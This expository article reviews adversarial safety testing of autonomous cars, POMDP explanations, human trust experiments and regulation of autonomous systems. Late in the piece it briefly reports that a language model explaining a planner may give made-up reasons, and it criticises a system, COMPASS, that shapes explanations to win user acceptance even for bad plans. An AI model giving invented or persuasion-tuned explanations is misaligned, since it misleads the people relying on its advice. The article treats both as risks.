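|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 3 seconds per step | 205 | 7.2 |
| ABT, low weight on closeness | 3 seconds per step | 192 | 8.0 |
| ABT, medium weight | 3 seconds per step | 179 | 6.9 |
| ABT, high weight | 3 seconds per step | 146 | 4.2 |
| STRIVE | 373 seconds per scene | 142 | 9.9 |

A scene took about eight steps, so CAT needed less than 30 seconds per scene. The comparison of scenes slightly favors CAT because it had ten attempts at each scene, while STRIVE had one. But CAT succeeded in 88% of its attempts in those 205 scenes, so with one attempt at each it would have found a collision in about 180, still many more than STRIVE.

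The distances are harder to interpret. Ang and Kurniawati write that CAT's colliding paths were the closest to the safe ones, but ABT's were closer at two of the three weights. Each average covers only the scenes in which that method found a collision, and ABT with a high weight may have found only the easy ones. More importantly for a safety rating, the average ranged from 4.2 to 9.9 depending on the solver and its settings, so standards bodies would have to specify both, as well as the safe paths.

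### Ranking four driving programs

Ang and Kurniawati then rated four machine-learning programs (TCP, TF++, NEAT and AIM) from the CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software. In one scenario, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. In the other, the car had to merge between two vehicles controlled by CAT. They ran each scenario on wet and dry roads, with ten safe paths and 50 colliding paths for each. Unlike the test of the simple controllers, this was a proper black-box test.

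To check the ranking, the researchers ran each program 5,000 times in each scenario against adversaries that followed randomly chosen safe paths, and counted the collisions. In all four combinations of scenario and road surface, programs with longer distances had fewer collisions. This is unlikely to be luck, since four programs can be ranked in 24 orders, though results on wet and dry roads are hardly independent. The rating also showed, unexpectedly, that NEAT was safer with pedestrians on a wet road than on a dry one, because it drove more slowly and braked earlier.

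The merging scenario ranked the programs in the same order as the leaderboard, where TCP had the fewest collisions with other vehicles, at 0.32 per kilometre, followed by TF++ at 0.5, NEAT at 0.74 and AIM at 1.53. The pedestrian scenario didn't match the leaderboard. Ang and Kurniawati suggest that this is because cars drive more slowly on the leaderboard's busier roads and so have more time to brake. That is plausible, but they say it needs further investigation. If they are right, a program's rank depends on how much traffic the tester puts on the road, and a buyer would need to know which kind of road the rating was for.

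The leaderboard keeps its test routes secret and can take up to four weeks to return a result. Ang and Kurniawati argue that their own tests don't need to be secret, because the adversary adapts to the car. That adaptation should stop developers from memorising a path, but it wouldn't stop them from tuning a car to be unusually cautious whenever a lone pedestrian appears on an empty road.

### From distance to safety

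Zeyn Saigol, the technical lead of a British project on automated vehicles, says in Connected Places Catapult's *Getting safety metrics right for connected and autonomous vehicles* that neither the number of collisions nor the time remaining before a collision is an adequate measure by itself. It is an open question whether SKD is a better one.

The evidence that a longer SKD means fewer accidents comes from cases where collisions were common enough to count. In those cases a tester could skip the SKD and simply run the simulations. The rating would be most useful for a car that almost never crashes, but nobody has shown that the relationship holds for such cars. The learned controller in the 2021 experiments had no collisions on either set of paths, so there was nothing to check its SKD against. It is reasonable to expect the pattern to continue among very safe cars, but this is an extrapolation.

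An SKD also doesn't measure how often accidents happen, and a car with twice the SKD isn't necessarily twice as safe. The measure ignores how likely people are to follow the colliding path. A pedestrian may have to turn and run at the car to follow one path, but only stumble to follow another that is farther away. Nor does the measure include impact speed, whereas Euro NCAP gives partial credit in many tests for slowing down before a collision. The Fréchet distance also leaves out timing, because it allows stops anywhere along either path. A pedestrian who pauses for a second in the middle of the road may be in serious danger, but the pause adds nothing to the distance. Ang and Kurniawati suggest looking for a more suitable measure.

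The results depend on the simulator. In the 2024 tests, CARLA produced both the distances and the collision counts that confirmed them. If it modelled tyre grip on wet roads incorrectly, both could be wrong in the same way and still agree. Neither paper reports a test on a physical car. Cai Huang and Kurniawati suggest adding a few physical trials with a dummy or a robot, but leave open how to combine them with the simulations.

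The main alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Both papers give the same reason for not relying on it, which is that the proof needs a complete specification, and that is very hard to write for something as complicated as a car in traffic. This is a good argument against expecting a proof that a car is safe in general. But a black-box test doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since the tester still has to decide what the adversary can do. The pedestrians in both papers moved at one fixed speed, and Ang and Kurniawati had not yet tested one who steps out from behind an obstacle. Euro NCAP already tests a child running out from behind parked vehicles.

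A proof would cover every case within its stated assumptions, but a search that finds no nearby collision may have missed one. The two methods can work together, and Cai Huang and Kurniawati treat safety assessment as a separate task from building components with guarantees. A ranking could help a buyer choose between two cars, but a regulator deciding whether to allow either on the road would also need to know how much distance is enough, and neither paper proposes a minimum.

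## Explanation, human users and public rules

A safety rating may help someone choose a car, but a person working beside a robot has to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice, and an explanation could help with that. Apart from her remark about SARSOP, Kurniawati has said very little about explanations. Her 2021 comments to ANU about the rescue-helicopter co-pilot concerned interface design. She said the mix of sound and visuals, and the complexity and precision of the information, could be refined once the system was fully developed and the interface was ready for testing.

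### What a POMDP offers an explainer

A POMDP is a promising source of reasons for a system's decisions because its beliefs, goals and predictions are explicit. For example, the inspection robot that may find its passage blocked could report that it puts the chance of a blockage at 20%, that swimming straight in is worth −12 on average, and that looking first is worth 4.72. The robot used these numbers to decide, so the explanation would be faithful to the calculation.

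Choices in larger problems are much harder to explain. With five actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 50 combinations per step and nearly 100 million billion sequences over ten steps. A solver samples a tiny fraction of them and averages the results. It can report which action had the best average, but there may be no short chain of reasoning behind that result.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, call this kind of reasoning opaque to human teammates. Their program leaves out most of the calculation and inserts one part of the POMDP into a prewritten sentence. For example, it can use the belief to produce "I am 67% confident about this assessment." Other templates state what the sensors detected, how often the camera misses a gunman, or the predicted outcome for someone who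 enters a building without protective gear.

### An experiment with a faulty robot

Wang and colleagues tested some of these sentences online with 220 people and analysed data from 202 of them. Each person played three missions in a simulated town, searching eight buildings per mission. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. Putting on or taking off protective gear took about 30 seconds, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

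Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one that sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe because its camera was faulty. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

| Information given with the robot's verdict | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 72% | 52% |
| Chemical sensor and camera readings | 4.28 | 74% | 43% |
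| Those readings plus the microphone's | 6.07 | 87% | 94% |
| A confidence percentage | 6.15 | 92% | 97% |

The readings from two sensors hardly helped. A participant might work out that the camera was unreliable but still not know whether a particular building was dangerous. The microphone could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera detected nobody. Explanations from the robot that was always right made no statistically significant difference to trust, understanding or performance.

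People's decisions were more encouraging than their trust scores, which look badly calibrated at first sight. The faulty robot scored 6.15 when it gave percentages. A perfect robot that explained nothing scored only slightly higher, at 6.39, according to *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill on the same experiment. That paper puts the faulty robot's error rate at 16.7%, so someone who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. People without explanations were right less often than that, and people who saw percentages were right more often.

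The averages suggest that, without explanations, people followed roughly 78% of the good advice and 57% of the bad. With percentages, they followed roughly 96% of the good and 28% of the bad. Restarted missions make these estimates imprecise, but this shift towards following more good advice and less bad advice is what calibrated trust should produce.

The results call for caution because all 18 people whom the researchers excluded for incomplete data came from the groups with explanations. They made up about one in nine of the people assigned to those groups, which may therefore have lost their least patient members. Participants also rated their own understanding. Those who saw only a percentage felt that they understood the robot's decision-making, although a percentage doesn't show how the robot makes decisions. Wang and colleagues found this concerning and pointed out that such a person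 couldn't diagnose the broken camera.

The percentages were useful because the robot's other sensors still worked, so its confidence fell when their readings conflicted with the camera's. A robot with a wrong model can be confident in a wrong answer. If the inspection robot's sensor misses 30% of blockages but its model uses a rate of 10%, then after a "clear" reading it will report a 2.7% chance of a blockage when the true chance is about 7.7%. An accurate explanation of that calculation would still mislead the user.

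### Shorter answers and better questions

More recent evidence is less favourable to explanation in general. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gave 104 people descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Both systems use programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), not POMDPs. Some participants got a full explanation of each action, some got a contrastive one ("why this instead of that?"), and others got none.

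Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. Winikoff's participants judged decisions that a working system had already made, and explanations didn't help Wang's participants either when the robot worked perfectly. The clear benefit came when people had to act on advice that might be wrong. This supports giving explanations that help people catch errors, but gives little support to explaining everything in the hope of being trusted. For home robots, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) recommends explaining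 only the actions likely to surprise people.

Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, apply the contrastive idea to policies computed with SARSOP. A robot searches a grid for a missing target, and the user draws the path they would have expected it to take. The program then compares the two plans using

V = α · μ

where μ lists how often each outcome is expected, with later occurrences counting for less, and α lists how many points each outcome is worth.

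In one example, finding the target was worth 500 points and visiting a place of interest was worth 3. The robot's policy scored 0.731 for finding the target and 0.036 for the visit, so its value was about 366. The user's path scored 0.296 and 0.684, so its value was about 150. Yet on the actual run the user's path would have earned 334 points to the robot's 270, because the user drew it after learning where the target was. The comparison lets the user see that the robot made a good decision but had bad luck.

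Kraske and colleagues wrote the English version of this explanation themselves and did not test it on users. They acknowledge that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to the user, because it assumes a person would stick to the drawn path whatever they saw on the way.

A language model could make such exchanges more flexible. Ho (2026), in *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains*, outlines doctoral research at Stanford in which a language model receives a planner's tree of possible futures and answers questions about a rover's route. Its answers may include made-up reasons that had nothing to do with the planner's choice. Wang's templates largely avoid this risk. Ho plans to reduce such errors by checking whether several models agree.

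*Mind the Prompt* (2026) uses a POMDP to decide how to explain a plan. Its system, COMPASS, maintains an estimate of the user's state of mind and chooses the tone, format and level of detail most likely to gain the user's acceptance. This goal is questionable because, if the plan is bad, a more acceptable explanation leaves the user worse off.

### Advice for a tired pilot

Kurniawati has dealt with the human user most directly in the helicopter project. The Australian Research Council awarded it $497,630 in 2021, and Safran Electronics and Defense Australasia is the industrial partner. Rescue helicopters usually fly without a co-pilot to leave space for equipment, medical staff and passengers. They also fly in storms and bushfires that would ground a commercial flight. ANU cites a 2005 study in which emergency medical helicopter missions had 28 times the accident rate of commercial aircraft.

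Kurniawati hoped that the system would adjust its suggestions to each pilot's fatigue and comfort with risk. After hours of searching, a tired pilot might be less able to manoeuvre precisely.

These adjustments raise different questions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that landing in a tight clearing instead of an open field saves time worth 5 points, and that the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. If a fresh pilot has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing in the clearing and none in the field, the clearing is better by 4 points. If fatigue raises the chance to one in 100, the clearing is worse by 5, and the system should recommend the field. But if the system then lowers the crash penalty to 400 because this pilot is bold, the clearing is again better, by 1 point, although the chance of a crash there is still one in 100.

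Allowing for a pilot's fatigue makes the prediction more accurate, but allowing for boldness changes how much weight the system gives to a crash, which would also affect the medical staff and the patient on board. Kurniawati does not say in these remarks whose tolerance for risk should count. Pilots would also find it harder to learn how reliable the advice was if it changed with the system's assessment of them, unless the system showed them the adjustment.

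Kim and Kurniawati's simulated emergency in Corsica tested planning performance, and pilots' trust is a separate matter.

### Whose concerns count

In July 2021, the ANU School of Computing introduced an article called *Better behaving bots* by saying that Kurniawati was "helping robots problem solve and care". A robot that behaves ethically takes other people's concerns into account when it acts. Developing a robot ethically means following a responsible process, which might include consulting the people it will affect and testing it honestly. A robot can meet either standard without meeting the other.

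In a POMDP, much of the behaviour depends on the rewards. Wang and colleagues' reconnaissance robot had separate reward weights for its teammate's health and for time. With a lower weight on health, it might let the teammate enter potentially dangerous places to finish sooner. A solver will optimise either version equally well, so people have to choose the weights.

In the roadmap chapter on trust and safety, Devitt and colleagues discuss ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project. There they argue that moral disagreement about machines is no different from other moral disagreement, so democratic institutions should settle it while respecting human rights and the rights of cultural groups. They also warn against designing systems for perfectly rational users, because real users have predictable biases.

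This argument more likely comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar than from Kurniawati, though she contributed to the chapter and helped lead the project. Lazar writes in *Trust and Safety Workshop* that he presented the project's approach at the workshop for the chapter and contributed a section to the chapter.

### The workshop's view of trust

According to the same chapter, people can trust a system when they believe it will act on shared values and is technically robust. The June 2024 workshop that ANU held with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group adopted a narrower definition. Assaad's policy brief on the workshop, *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, defines trust as "confidence in the reliability of a system" when people use it as intended. People who trust a system too little may ignore or misuse it, and those who trust it too much may miss its errors.

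The group goes further and claims that technical approaches "will not capture the foundational human element of trust". Machines cannot trust, so measures to build confidence have to be directed at people. One accident can destroy that confidence almost at once.

On a purely technical account, trust would only need to be calibrated to the system's estimated reliability. One accident in 10,000 trips should then not destroy trust unless it reveals something new, such as a fault the manufacturer had hidden. People who abandoned the system anyway would be trusting it too little.

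The group is right that reliability alone doesn't determine how people will use a machine. Wang's faulty robot had the same broken camera in every version, yet its teams succeeded in 52% or 97% of missions depending on one added sentence. But the group's definition concerns reliability, and nobody can tell too much trust from too little without a technical estimate of how reliable the machine is, so the human element can add to the technical work but not replace it.

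The group made four recommendations: define trust for each specific context, classify what autonomous systems can and cannot do in each context, educate the public about those capabilities and limits, and involve the affected groups in design across disciplines. It did not recommend that machines explain themselves. Education might correct a general misconception, but Wang's two-sensor result suggests that it has limits. Someone who knows that a robot has a bad camera can't tell from that alone whether to put on protective gear now.

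### Rules and incentives

The workshop group observed that the law requires assurance of safety but not of trustworthiness, and looked for other incentives. Its example was ANCAP, the voluntary Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP. ANCAP's ratings make manufacturers compete on safety. Devitt and colleagues report that the share of vehicle types sold in Australia that had five stars rose from 0% to 75% between 2002 and 2014. The rise suggests that manufacturers respond to ratings, although better technology and other pressures may explain some of it.

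Binding rules were less developed. When Devitt and colleagues were writing in 2021, Australia's aviation regulator applied its requirements for remotely piloted aircraft to all uncrewed aircraft, regardless of their autonomy. Uncrewed ships generally could not meet the laws written for crewed ships, so their operators had to ask for exemptions.

The chapter favours "anticipatory regulation", in which regulators and industry write rules together and revise them as they learn. Three years later, the workshop group still saw few good examples of this. Aviation had tried it, but the pace and scale of the technology had made it difficult.

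A POMDP robot could answer queries from the chapter's proposed monitoring service with its current belief and predictions, much as Wang's did. But the chapter makes an exception for places where communication is difficult, such as undersea mines. Kurniawati's inspection robots are meant for similar places, including the underwater supports of oil rigs, where a regulator might have to wait for the robot to surface before querying it.
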